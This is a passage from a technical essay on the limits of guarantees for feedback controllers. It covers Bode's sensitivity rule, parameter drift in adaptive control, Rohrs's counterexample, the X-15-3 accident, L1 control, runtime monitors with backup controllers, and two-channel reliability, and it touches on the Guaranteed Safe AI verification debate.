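Some limits apply however the designer chooses the controller. *Sensitivity*, S, compares the size of a steady swing with feedback to the size that the equations give without it. At S = 0.1, feedback cuts the swing tenfold. At S = 1 it makes no difference, and above 1 it makes the swing larger. Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, found that the values of S at different frequencies are tied together. For an unstable plant, the rule is

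∫ ln S(ω) dω = π × (sum of the plant's growth rates)

where ω is the frequency in radians per second and the integral runs from zero to infinity. The example plant has a single growth rate of 1, so the integral is π for every stabilising gain. Suppressing a band of frequencies adds a negative amount, and amplification elsewhere has to make up for it and supply the π as well. This is one way to calculate how much harder an unstable plant is to control.

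The rule holds only if the loop's response to fast signals falls off at least as steeply as 1/ω², which the two lags ensure. Without them the response falls off only as 1/ω, and the integral is π(1 − k/2), which is −9π at k = 20. In the model without lags, the controller suppresses disturbances at every frequency, so the model misses the amplification at some frequencies that strong control causes when the lags are present.

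With the lags in place, k = 5 reduces the effect of a constant push to a quarter but amplifies a swing with a period of about 1.2 seconds by a factor of 2.3. At k = 12, the effect of the push falls to an eleventh, but a swing with a period of about 0.8 seconds grows eightfold. A rough calculation shows why a cleverer design cannot avoid this amplification. Suppose a controller can influence motions only up to 10 radians per second, and the designer wants a tenfold reduction of everything below 2 radians per second. That reduction contributes −2 × ln 10, or about −4.6, to the integral. The remaining 8 radians per second must then contribute 4.6 + π, so S must average about 2.6 there. For a stable plant, the average would be about 1.8.

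Lavretsky and Krstic found a similar trade-off in their simulated F-16. Their basic controller cut the response to the airflow disturbance to 0.59 at the rocking frequency of 2 radians per second, and adding a disturbance estimator cut it to 0.23. In both designs, the peak response moved to a higher frequency, where the airflow's effect grew by about a quarter.

Bode's rule covers linear loops, but it also limits a network whose output varies smoothly when the system is near the target state, because the network acts almost linearly there. This matters when training leaves out some disturbances. If every simulated gust is slow, the policy earns more reward by suppressing slow motions even though it amplifies fast ones, and the harm from that amplification never appears in the trials.

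### The dispute over proofs about physical systems

The same gap between model and machine is central to a wider argument about formal proof in AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees using a formal safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier. In the example, the specification might be that x stays between −2 and 2, the world model is the equation with its limit D, and the verifier is the program that checks V.

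Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof applies to symbols rather than to physical systems. One of his examples is NASA's Perseverance rover, whose landing software engineers checked with a verification tool. The guarantee covered bugs in the program but not the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer that ran the program. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes about a fifth of the risk to software, so flawless code would leave the other four fifths. Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. The example plant with k = 20 illustrates the problem. It is stable with two lags of 0.05 seconds but not with two of 0.1 seconds, so an actuator can slow with wear until the proof no longer applies, without any visible damage.

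*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, concedes that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that the model need not be exact if its range of possible behaviour includes whatever the real system does. This answers the lag problem well. Suppose the designer assumes only that the two lags are equal, constant and no longer than 0.2 seconds. Routh's test then shows, without the exact value, that k = 5 is stable for every such pair and that k = 20 fails once the lags exceed 0.084 seconds. The reply also relies on monitors that compare the model's predictions with incoming data and switch to a backup. It cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained in a simulator that represented the contact between ball and rubber with three extra springs. The simulator was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but, as the reply notes,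 nobody had certified a limit on the simulator's error, so it is an example of a successful approximation more than of a guarantee.

Steve Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark wrote another of the proposals that Dickson criticised. Omohundro replied that engineers have tested rules for designing bridges and know where those rules are valid, and that millions of bridges stand for a long time. A proof assistant, he argued, could check that a new design follows the rules, and anyone could recheck the result without trusting the designer. He also argued that testing suits ordinary use but fails against an adversary who searches for the rare input that breaks a system, whereas a proof can cover every input in a stated class.

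Another participant replied that bridge rules work because the people who apply them want a sound bridge. A search for designs that satisfy the rules and still collapse would probably find some. Training is such a search, even though nobody intends harm. The penalty with r = 1/360 drove the gain to 20 because reacting quickly had no drawback in the model, and the optimum lay exactly where the model was wrong.

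The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Dickson expects verification to keep improving cars and drones, while Omohundro accepted that proofs cannot prevent physical failures and aimed to bound their probability. Calculating such a bound requires failure rates for real parts, which come from experience with those parts. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), a self-described supporter of formal verification, complains mainly about papers that over-claim. Part of the disagreement is about harms that are hard to define, and Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, considers the limits on specifying correct behaviour fundamental. This is much less of a problem for flight controllers, because "stay within these angles and speeds" is easy to write down.

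For such a controller, the disagreement is about whether the theorem's set of models includes the real machine. An engineer can settle much of this on a test bench by measuring the actuator's lags and allowing for wear. But a set that varies only those lags leaves out sensor delay. In the example plant, with k = 5 and two lags of 0.1 seconds, a further delay of 0.15 seconds in the sensor causes instability.

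## Controllers that adapt to a fault while running

A fixed gain has to suit every condition the plant will meet. With k = 3, the example plant becomes unstable when its actuator drops to 30% strength. A gain of 20 would keep it stable under that fault, but with the two actuator lags it makes the healthy plant unstable. An *adaptive controller* adjusts its own parameters during operation according to the errors it measures. Its adjustment rule responds to an error whatever the cause, so it may help with unforeseen faults. But the adjustments form a second feedback loop around the first, and that loop can also become unstable.

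### A gain that adjusts itself

Suppose the designer does not know how quickly the plant runs away. Its equation is then dx/dt = ax + u + d, where a is an unknown number. Leave out d for the moment, keep u = −kx, and let the gain grow by the rule

dk/dt = g x²

where the designer chooses g, the adaptation rate. As long as x differs from zero, k rises, and once k exceeds a, x shrinks.

Since k now changes as well as x, the Lyapunov function has to include both:

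V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2g), with k* = a + 1

The controller doesn't need k*, which appears only in the proof. The first term of V changes at a rate of (a − k)x² and the second at (k − k*)x², which add up to −x² whatever a is. V therefore never rises, so x and k stay bounded. Because k is bounded and can only grow, it must level off. The total growth of k is the integral of x² over time, so that integral is finite and x must go to zero.

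If x starts at 1 and k at 0, with g = 1, then k settles at 2.41 when a = 1 and at 6.16 when a = 3. Before k is large enough to bring x down, x climbs to 1.41 when a = 1 and to 3.16 when a = 3. The theorem covers both cases, but when a = 3, an actuator with a largest push of 2 could not bring x back even from 1.

The same rule works for the weakened actuator. If the strength drops to 30% when x = 1 and k = 3, x rises to 1.02, then returns to zero as k increases to 5.2. Multiplying the second term of V by the remaining strength b extends the proof to every b above zero.

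### How the gain drifts

Now add a steady push, d = 1, with a = 1 again. At any gain k, the push holds x near 1/(k − 1), which is never zero, so k never stops growing. Putting this value of x into the rule for k and solving gives

(k − 1)³ = (k₀ − 1)³ + 3 g d² t

where k₀ is the starting gain. With g = 1 and k₀ = 5, the gain and the error develop as follows.

| Time | Gain k | Error x |
|---|---|---|
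| 0 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 5 minutes | 10.9 | 0.10 |
| 10 minutes | 13.3 | 0.08 |
| 19 minutes | 16.2 | 0.07 |

The two actuator lags limit the stable gain to 16.2. Above that, x starts to oscillate, which makes x² larger and k rise even faster. Engineers call the slow growth of k *parameter drift*. A ten-minute simulation would show only improvement, with the error down by two thirds. An hour-long simulation without the lags would look just as good, because no gain above 1 is unstable in that model. A tester would find this instability only by including the lags and running the simulation for more than 19 minutes, or 77 minutes if the push is half as large.

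The proof fails because the disturbance adds a term x d to the rate of change of V, making it −x² + x d. This rate is positive whenever x lies between 0 and d, and it has no term that makes V decrease when k is large.

Drift also limits what a test can show. A fixed controller that passes a gust test will pass it again if the machine is the same, but an adaptive controller that passed at k = 5 may behave differently once its gain has drifted to k = 15. A test of an adaptive controller therefore covers only the gains reached during that test.

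### Rohrs's counterexample

In the late 1970s, theorists proved stability for designs known as *model reference adaptive control*. The designer specifies a reference model, a simple equation for how the plant should respond, and a rule adjusts the controller's gains until the plant's output matches the model's. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) found in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that the proofs all assumed the designer knows the plant's *relative degree*, roughly the number of lags between command and output. The example plant has a relative degree of 1 without the actuator lags and 3 with them. Real machines always have further lags at high frequencies, so nobody knows the true number.

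The assumption matters because the proofs hold only if the loop never shifts a sine wave by more than 90°. One lag stays within that limit, but several together exceed it. Rohrs and colleagues also showed that the adjustment rule multiplies the error by a measured signal, adds up the result over time, and multiplies again. If the error and the measured signal contain a sine wave of the same frequency, the output can grow without limit while the error stays small.

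*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) contains corrected versions of the simulations, after two colleagues found errors in the earlier ones. A journal published the work in 1985. The plant was easy to control and stable even without a controller. The designer's model included the plant's main lag of one second but left out two well-damped lags about fifteen times faster. By Routh's test, the loop is stable up to a feedback gain of about 17, and the simulations started at 0.65.

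| Reference to follow | Disturbance in the measured output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | gains grow steadily, then instability |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | none | no instability observed |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | instability |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | output seems to settle, feedback gain drifts until instability |
| 0 | 3, constant | output settles for a long time with an error, then instability |

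At 16.1 radians per second the loop inverts a sine wave, so corrections reinforce the error. The drift in the last two rows does not require a particular frequency. According to Rohrs and colleagues, it occurs however small the disturbance is, and the time to instability varies inversely with the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. The example plant shows the same relationship. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods of control. Simulation is strong evidence for this because a single unstable run is enough to refute a claim of stability.

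The paper set off a controversy. Xargay, Dobrokhodov and colleagues (2010) recount in *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control* that Karl Åström and Brian Anderson explained the instabilities and that others changed the adjustment rules. One change, the σ-modification, adds a leak, so the rule for the example plant becomes dk/dt = g x² − σk. With σ = 0.01 and the steady push of 1, k levels off at 5.3 and x at 0.23. Without a push, the leak reduces k to 1, and x settles at 0.1 instead of zero. The e-modification makes the leak proportional to the error. A third change, projection, caps the gains. A cap of 12 would keep the example plant's gain below the limit of 16.2, but the designer has to know roughly where that limit lies. With that cap, the plant also becomes unstable if the actuator falls below about 8% strength.

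All of these repairs limit how much the controller can adapt. Xargay and colleagues consider them only partly successful because they prevent drift but reduce accuracy, and don't quantify how the system behaves while it is adapting.

### The X-15-3 accident

An adaptive controller had already played a part in a fatal X-15 accident in 1967. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that was released from a B-52 bomber and reached Mach 6.7. It flew from fairly dense air to almost none and back, so the effect of its control surfaces changed enormously within minutes. The third aircraft, X-15-3, carried an adaptive controller called the MH-96. According to *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, the MH-96 monitored its own output at the frequencies where instability would appear first. It raised its gains when it detected no oscillation at those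 frequencies and lowered them when it did. This design kept the gains close to the edge of stability. Pilots generally rated X-15-3 as good as or better than the other two aircraft, which had conventional controllers.

Major Michael Adams flew X-15-3 on its 65th flight on 15 November 1967. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timeline of the flight.

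| Minutes after release | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | At about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experimental probe in the right wingtip begins to arc and disturbs the electrical system for almost three minutes |
| 1:21 | Adams reports warning lights for the computer and the instruments |
| 1:33 | A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre exceeds its angles, and a slow yaw to the right begins |
| 2:21 | Adams reports that the pitch and roll dampers have dropped out |
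| 2:44 | The aircraft passes its highest point, about 261,000 feet |
| 2:58 | Adams switches to direct control of the small thrusters and leaves the MH-96 engaged |
| 3:54 | Adams reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an inverted dive |
| 4:30 | The MH-96 begins a *limit cycle*, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drives the control surfaces back and forth at their top speed of 26° per second |
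| 4:47 | The aircraft begins to break up |

Adams was killed. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from a limit cycle, which the MH-96 was known to enter near its maximum gain. They think the aircraft would probably not have broken up if Adams had disengaged the controller. They also blame management, which had not required environmental tests of the probe because nobody considered it critical to flight. They blame the ground controllers too, who kept telling Adams that he was in good shape while their own data were erratic. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, add that the failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments affected the pilot's decisions as well as the aircraft's motion.

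*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in aerospace to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The adaptive controller planned for NASA's Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15's, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

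In 2008, Dydek and colleagues simulated the aircraft to see how a modern controller would have performed. They based the simulation on flight records, wind-tunnel data and theory, and reconstructed the MH-96 from published descriptions. They modelled the electrical disturbance as the right-hand pitch-and-roll control surface suddenly losing 80% of its effectiveness 80 seconds into the flight. With the reconstructed MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted in heading, spun and entered a limit cycle, much as the real one had. With a controller that has a Lyapunov proof and allows for both weakened actuators and limits on their travel, it completed its manoeuvre, though the damaged surface was at or near its limit for long periods. They concluded that with such a controller "all of the 200 flights, without a single exception, would have been performed safely".

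The simulation supports only a much smaller claim, that on this model and with this fault, the new design keeps control where the reconstructed MH-96 loses it. The fault was a constant loss of strength, which the new controller's equations allow for. The real disturbance was intermittent and also affected the dampers and the instruments. A formula that steered towards the planned height and speed replaced the pilot, so the simulation left out human errors such as misreading a display or forgetting to switch something off. Dydek and colleagues say that the model could not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin, and that it probably becomes inaccurate soon after the dive begins. They give limits for how far the control surfaces can move but mention none for how fast, although the real surfaces were moving at their top speed when the aircraft broke up. Such a speed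 limit delays large commands, and a similar effect made the example plant unstable.

The later version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), presents the work more cautiously, as "how and what if" scenarios.

### L1 adaptive control

The repairs to the older rules keep the loop stable by slowing the adaptation down. *L1 adaptive control*, developed in the 2000s, allows fast adaptation but filters rapid changes out of the resulting correction. On the example plant, the controller would be u = −5x + v, and the closed loop would follow dx/dt = −4x + v if the model were exact. A single signal σ represents everything the model leaves out, such as wind, a wrong value of a, or a weak actuator. Many times a second, an estimator predicts x, compares the prediction with the measured x, and corrects its estimate of σ. The controller then sets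 v to minus the filtered estimate. Under a steady push, the estimate settles at the size of the push and does not drift.

The theorem that Xargay and colleagues use treats the plant as an unknown linear system, G, with a disturbance that may depend on the output. It has two conditions. With M for the target behaviour and C for the filter,

H = G M / (C G + (1 − C) M) must be stable, and

(peak gain of H(1 − C)) × L < 1

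The *peak gain* is the largest output that an input no larger than 1 can produce. L limits how steeply the disturbance changes with the output. If both conditions hold, the plant's output and the control signal stay close, from the first moment, to those of an ideal version of the controller that is given the exact σ and does not adapt. The older theorems guaranteed only eventual convergence.

Both conditions depend on the unknown plant G, so the designer has to check them for every plant considered possible. If the example plant had no lags, a filter that lets through changes up to 8 radians per second would satisfy the second condition for any L below 8. With the two 0.1-second lags in G, the first condition fails for every filter faster than about 4 radians per second. By checking these conditions, the designer can therefore detect the instability that the Lyapunov proof for k = 20 missed,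 but only if G includes the lags.

### Flying the counterexample

Xargay and colleagues tested Rohrs's counterexample in flight. They added an adaptive controller to a small unmanned aeroplane with a commercial autopilot, and the controller adjusted the turn-rate command sent to the autopilot. They put a software filter between the aeroplane's measured turn rate and the adaptive controller, which introduced dynamics the controller was not designed for. The filter had a natural frequency of 1.5 radians per second, about as fast as the aeroplane itself could respond.

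The researchers compared conventional model reference control, the same method with the e-modification, and L1 control. They tuned the conventional and L1 controllers to tolerate the same delay of about 0.15 seconds in simulation. The L1 design used an adaptation rate of 30,000 and a filter that passed frequencies up to 0.6 radians per second. Most of the tests were *hardware-in-the-loop* simulations, which connect the real flight electronics to a simulated aircraft.

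| Test | Conventional | With e-modification | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software filter, simulated | Follows slow commands, fails briefly at 1 rad/s, unstable at 1.6 | Stable, follows poorly even at low speed | Stable, follows slow commands closely |
| Same filter, in flight at 1.6 rad/s | Gains drift, commands exceed 100° per second | Stable, misses even the constant part of the command | Stable, follows the constant part only |
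| Lightly damped bending and a 20° per second disturbance, simulated | Recovers once, unstable the second time | Stable, with large oscillations | Stable after 5 seconds of oscillation |
| Left aileron jams at −6° and later comes free, simulated | Recovers in 20 seconds, unstable when the aileron comes free | Recovers in 35 seconds, then 50 | Recovers in 15 seconds both times |

The lower two rows show how much the conventional controller's behavior depends on what happened earlier. It survived the disturbance the first time but failed when the same disturbance was repeated. It also kept control with the aileron jammed, then lost control when the fault went away.

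The aileron test is weak evidence that adaptation is needed, because the autopilot alone also recovered in about 20 seconds, with nearly full performance. In earlier flights with locked surfaces, the aeroplane became unstable without L1 control, but the engineers had deliberately detuned the autopilot for those flights to show what L1 could restore.

The flights agreed with the simulations on the main points. In both, the loop with the filter inverted a sine wave at 1.6 radians per second, and the conventional controller failed at that frequency while L1 did not. When the engineers raised the conventional controller's adaptation rates by half, its gains drifted slowly at first and then diverged. In another flight they let it go unstable and then engaged L1, which regained control in about 1.5 seconds. Switching controllers this way requires a monitor to decide when to switch.

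In flight, real air disturbed the aeroplane in a way that nobody had programmed into the simulations, and two new problems appeared. The conventional controller's gains slowly diverged, even without the filter. L1 produced oscillations of about one cycle a second for about three seconds, because the engineers had set the limits on its estimate too tight for the turbulence. Neither problem endangered the aeroplane.

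The proof covers every plant that meets its conditions, but does not show whether this aeroplane meets them. The hardware-in-the-loop runs could include a bending structure and a jammed aileron without risking the aeroplane, but only in modelled form. The flight tests used the real aeroplane, with one added filter that the experimenters had designed, at a handful of frequencies. The tests are therefore evidence that L1 resists the failure that Rohrs found, and give some reason to expect it to resist similar lags. Independent tests would add weight, because the developers of L1 took part in this one. Lena Valavani, who had worked on the counterexample, also took part.

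### Disturbance observers and learned predictions

The estimator in L1 control belongs to a wider family, the *disturbance observers*, which infer an unknown force from the difference between what the model predicts and what the machine does. For the example plant, such an observer is

dx̂/dt = x + u + f̂ + 2ω(x − x̂)

df̂/dt = ω²(x − x̂)

Here x̂ is the predicted state, f̂ is the estimate of the total disturbance f, and ω sets the speed of the correction. Engineers call this an *extended state observer*, or ESO, because it treats the disturbance as an extra state of the plant. If f changes by at most R per second, f̂ ends up within 2R/ω of it. With ω = 4, R = 1 and the controller u = −5x − f̂, the estimate is off by at most 0.5 and x stays within 0.125 of zero. In the model, a larger ω would reduce both errors. With the two lags, however, the loop becomes unstable when ω exceeds about 5.5,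 because the observer counts the effect of the push arriving late as a disturbance, which the controller then acts to cancel.

An observer can react to a disturbance only after the machine has begun to move. A neural network trained on earlier flights can predict part of the disturbance from the current motion, leaving less for the observer to estimate. Neural-Fly, the 2022 drone controller that learned from 12 minutes of flight, similarly combined a trained network with adjustment in flight. Its network, fixed after training, supplied a set of force patterns common to different winds. In flight, the controller adjusted only the few numbers that set the strength of each pattern, using a rule that included a leak. Adaptation was therefore fast and had few numbers that could drift, but it could represent only forces that were combinations of the learned patterns.

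In *Neural-ESO*, Zhang, Suganda and colleagues (2026) keep a full observer running beside the network. They first fly the drone with an ordinary ESO and record its estimates, then train the network to reproduce them from the drone's position, velocity and previous command. In use, the network supplies a prediction f_N and the observer estimates only the remainder. On the example plant with ω = 4, a network that removes 80% of the disturbance would cut the largest error from 0.125 to 0.025. A network with its sign reversed would raise it to 0.25, which is still bounded. When conditions change, the network is retrained on the sum of the two estimates, so the drone can collect new data while the observer protects it.

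Their theorem assumes that the true disturbance and the control signal change at bounded rates and that the desired path is bounded. It also needs a limit on how steeply the network's output can change with its input, which training enforces by limiting the size of each layer's weights. Under these conditions, the errors of the controller and the observer stay within a fixed distance of zero after a finite time. The limit on steepness matters because the network's input includes the drone's own motion. A tracking error changes the network's prediction, which changes the command and therefore the motion, and a steep enough network could amplify the error each time this loop repeats.

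The first assumption, that the disturbance changes at a bounded rate, is the hardest to justify for a fault. The disturbance in the equations may depend on the machine's position and velocity, and then its rate of change is bounded only if the motion is. In the example plant with k = 5 and an actuator at 80% strength, the shortfall equals x, so it changes at a bounded rate only as long as x does not grow without limit, which is part of what the theorem is meant to prove. A sudden jam violates the assumption when it happens, though the theorem can apply again from the new state if the error is not too large by then. The model also leaves out any lag between a command and its effect.

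Zhang and colleagues tested the controller on a real quadrotor landing in *ground effect*, the extra lift near a surface. They also placed a slope near the landing zone and flew fast figures of eight close to the ground in turbulence, neither of which was in the training data. They report that it operated more reliably than the leading learned controllers they compared it with. These tests changed the air around the drone but left its hardware intact, so they provide evidence about unfamiliar disturbances but little about a broken motor.

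In *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, a simulated humanoid suffered actuator faults and responded with a correction learned during the run. Adding a correction to an existing controller helps with proofs because the designer can cap the correction's size. Let the example controller be u = −3x + w, where the learned correction w never exceeds W in size. In the healthy plant, even the worst correction is only another bounded disturbance, and x stays within (D + W)/2 of zero. At 30% strength and without wind, the plant follows dx/dt = 0.1x + 0.3w, so a good correction can bring x back from anywhere below 3W. A cap of 0.5 adds up to 0.25 to the healthy plant's error and makes recovery possible from anywhere below 1.5 after the fault. A larger cap allows recovery from further away but lets a bad correction do more damage, and the designer has to choose the cap before knowing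 which fault will occur.

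## Monitors and backup controllers

A designer can leave a learned controller its full authority until the state becomes dangerous, rather than capping what it may do. A *monitor*, a small program running beside the controller, compares the state with a boundary the designer set in advance. When the state reaches the boundary, the monitor disconnects the learned controller and connects a *backup controller*, a simpler one that has been proved able to bring the plant back from there. The proof covers only the backup and the boundary, so the designer does not have to prove anything about the network.

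### Where to switch

Suppose that the example plant's actuator has a largest push of 10 and the disturbance never exceeds 2. With the actuator pushing back as hard as it can against the worst disturbance, x changes at a rate of x − 10 + 2, which is negative only while x is below 8. Below 8 the plant can always recover, and above 8 some disturbances carry it off. (The same holds on the negative side.)

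Suppose the monitor switches to the backup u = −5x, limited to a magnitude of 10, when x reaches 6. At x = 6 the backup pushes with its full strength, so x falls at a rate of at least 2. By the Lyapunov argument for k = 5, x ends up within 0.5 of zero, whatever the network did before the switch. The monitor can return control to the network when x has fallen to 4, which takes at most 0.69 seconds. If it returned control just below 6, the two controllers might alternate rapidly.

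The gap between 6 and 8 allows time for switching. If a badly malfunctioning network pushes outwards with 10 while the disturbance adds 2, x rises from 6 to 8 in 0.105 seconds, and the monitor has to detect this and switch within that time. The two actuator lags of 0.1 seconds make recovery harder, because the actuator keeps pushing outwards for a while after the backup commands the opposite. With the lags, the plant is sure to recover only if the monitor switches below about 4.5, so switching at 6, which is proved safe without them, can fail.

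A fault also moves the limit. If the actuator keeps a fraction b of its strength, recovery is certain only below 10b − 2.

| Actuator strength left | Recovery certain below | Switch at 6 | Switch at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | safe | safe |
| 80% | 6 | no margin | safe |
| 60% | 4 | fails | safe |
| 50% | 3 | fails | no margin |
| 20% | 0 | fails | fails |

With 40% of the strength gone, the monitor connects the backup at 6 as designed, but the backup can no longer stop x from growing against a steady push of 2. Switching at 3 would have covered this fault, but it would also interrupt a good learned controller whenever the task took x beyond 3, for instance to follow a target that moves out to 5. The designer has to choose the switching point in advance, as with the cap on a learned correction.

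Engineers can also try to make the backup recover from more situations by training it too. *Assured Autonomy Using Dynamic Monitors and Simulation (ADAM DMS)* (Robertson and Manghwani, 2022) describes a quadcopter system that learned both a monitor and a recovery policy, entirely in simulation. A gust near a building can flip a quadcopter into a position from which a skilled human pilot can often recover but its ordinary autopilot does not. The policy found two ways to recover a nearly inverted drone: turn it upright, or stabilise it upside down, climb, and turn it over later. The second needs less height. Part of the work used a simple simulator without wind, and the project ended before the planned transfer of the policy to the more accurate simulator. A learned backup may cope with more situations than a simple one, but it lacks the proof that justified having a backup. Robertson and Manghwani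 do not claim a guarantee, and they observe that "there will always be assumptions that can be violated".

### Changing the command as little as needed

A switch replaces the learned command completely. A *safety filter* instead passes on the command closest to the learned one that still keeps the plant safe. One common version uses a *control barrier function*, a function h of the state that is positive inside the allowed region and zero at its edge. The filter requires that, for every allowed disturbance,

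dh/dt ≥ −α h

where the designer chooses the positive number α. The state may approach the edge quickly while it is far away, but the permitted speed shrinks to zero as h does, so the state never crosses. Among the commands that satisfy this inequality, the filter chooses the one with the smallest squared distance from the learned command.

To keep x below 6 in the example, take h = 6 − x. Its rate of change is −(x + u + d), which is lowest at d = 2. With α = 2 the inequality becomes

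u ≤ 10 − 3x

A mirror-image inequality applies on the other side. At x = 3 the filter allows any command up to 1, so a learned command of 0 passes unchanged. At x = 5 the upper limit is −5, so the filter replaces a command of 0 with −5 but leaves −7 alone. At x = 6 the limit is −8, which the actuator can deliver. If the edge were at 9, the limit there would be −11, which the actuator cannot deliver, so h would not be a valid barrier function.

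The filter corrects only as much as the model requires, so it leaves little margin for model error. At 60% strength, a command of −8 produces a push of −4.8, and x rises past 6 even in still air. The simple switch would have commanded −10 at x = 6, and the resulting push of −6 would at least have held x in place.

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) calculates the safe region by solving a game in which the controller tries to keep the plant within its limits and the disturbance works against it. The solution gives the region and the best safe action at each point. The learned controller may do anything inside the region, and the computed action takes over at the edge. The computation grows steeply with the number of state variables, as it does for Lyapunov proofs. Engineers had often protected learning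 robots by simpler means, such as a pilot ready to take over, an empty test track or a safety net. Fisac and colleagues point out that handing control to a pilot is a well-known cause of accidents.

### Two channels, one of them possibly perfect

If a learned controller and its backup each fail once in 1,000 flights, they are likely to fail together more often than the one in a million that multiplying the two rates gives. Experiments with independently written programs have shown that some situations are hard for any program, so when the first program fails, the second is more likely than usual to fail too.

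Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplying probabilities is justified. The idea came from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its primary system contained about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that they were free of faults. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, and either system could shut the reactor down. One might claim that the secondary system has no design faults and will never fail, however long it runs. Littlewood and Rushby call this "perfection" and assign it a probability because the claim may be wrong.

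Let A be the complex channel and B the simple one. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it has to act, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect.

1. The system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect, since a perfect B always acts correctly.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails every time A does.
3. Whether B contains a fault is a fact about B as a whole and doesn't depend on the occasion. Given p_A and p_B, it therefore carries no information about whether A fails this time.

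The probability of system failure is then at most p_A × p_B. Step 3 would not work if p_B were the probability that B fails on a particular occasion, because that probability does depend on how hard the occasion is.

For a learned controller, p_A would be the chance per flight that the controller takes the plant to the boundary. Engineers can estimate it from random trials if those trials resemble real use. The second number, p_B, is the probability that the monitor and the backup are not both perfect. Suppose that p_A is 1 in 1,000 and the engineers are 99% sure that the monitor and the backup are perfect, so p_B is 1 in 100. The product is 1 in 100,000, which is a hundred times better than the controller alone and requires only a fairly modest claim about the monitor and the backup.

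Littlewood and Rushby say that a mathematically proved system can still be imperfect, because perfection means never failing in operation, while a proof is relative to a specification that may be flawed. The proof that the switch at 6 is safe is correct, but the backup is imperfect on a plant whose actuator can lose 40% of its strength. The engineers therefore have to include in p_B the chance that the model is wrong, which they cannot get from a proof.

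### Shared sensors and shared models

The product also assumes that doubts about A and B are separate. In practice the two channels often have something in common, and Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for the probability of a fault that defeats both:

C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

They suggest that 1 in 100,000 is a plausible and conservative value for C. With p_A at 1 in 1,000 and p_B at 1 in 100, the total is about 2 in 100,000. Improving p_A and p_B to 1 in 10,000 each would reduce their product to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000 because C does not change. Better proofs and more tests of the separate channels would then barely reduce the total.

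In the example plant, if the controllers and the monitor share a sensor and its measurement of x sticks at zero, the network commands no push, the monitor doesn't switch to the backup, and x runs away. The backup's proof doesn't cover this fault, because it assumes that the backup receives the true state. An error in a shared model does similar damage, for instance when the network's simulator and the backup's proof both omit the actuator lags. A weakened actuator also harms both the network and the backup, since both push through it. If the 40% loss occurs on one flight in 10,000 and half of those flights end in a runaway, it adds 5 in 100,000 to the failure rate, five times the product calculated above.

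In February 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines over Europe because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two computers for controlling the fuel pumps and used the one it rated healthier, but a fault stopped that computer's commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device detected the low fuel level and generated a warning, but the warning system ignored it unless both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms. This rule made the monitor depend on the health rating that had already gone wrong.

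False alarms can be dangerous. In May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, went through a succession of stalls. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as evidence of a faulty data connection, because its designers considered such a roll implausible. The aircraft did roll that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main instrument displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor met its specification, but its designers had been wrong about which motions were possible.

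Littlewood and Rushby also give a formula for this risk. A monitor can raise a false alarm at any time, so a reliable main controller doesn't reduce the rate. If a false alarm could be catastrophic, they would want the probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect to be as low as one in a million, or about one in 1,000 if test results of similar strength support it. If a false alarm only sends the pilots to a checklist, a much weaker claim is enough. They also advise monitoring a property taken directly from the safety argument. For the A340, that property would have been the distribution of fuel among the tanks, and monitoring it would have raised an alarm much earlier than monitoring for a low level in one tank.

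These are single incidents and do not provide a rate. For diverse channels in general, Littlewood and Rushby cite the Airbus flight control systems, which have extensive operating experience with apparently no critical failure where designers used diversity. They do not count how often a monitor stepped in or how often it did so needlessly. An operator would need both counts and the hours flown to use the formulas.

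### Testing the model against recent data

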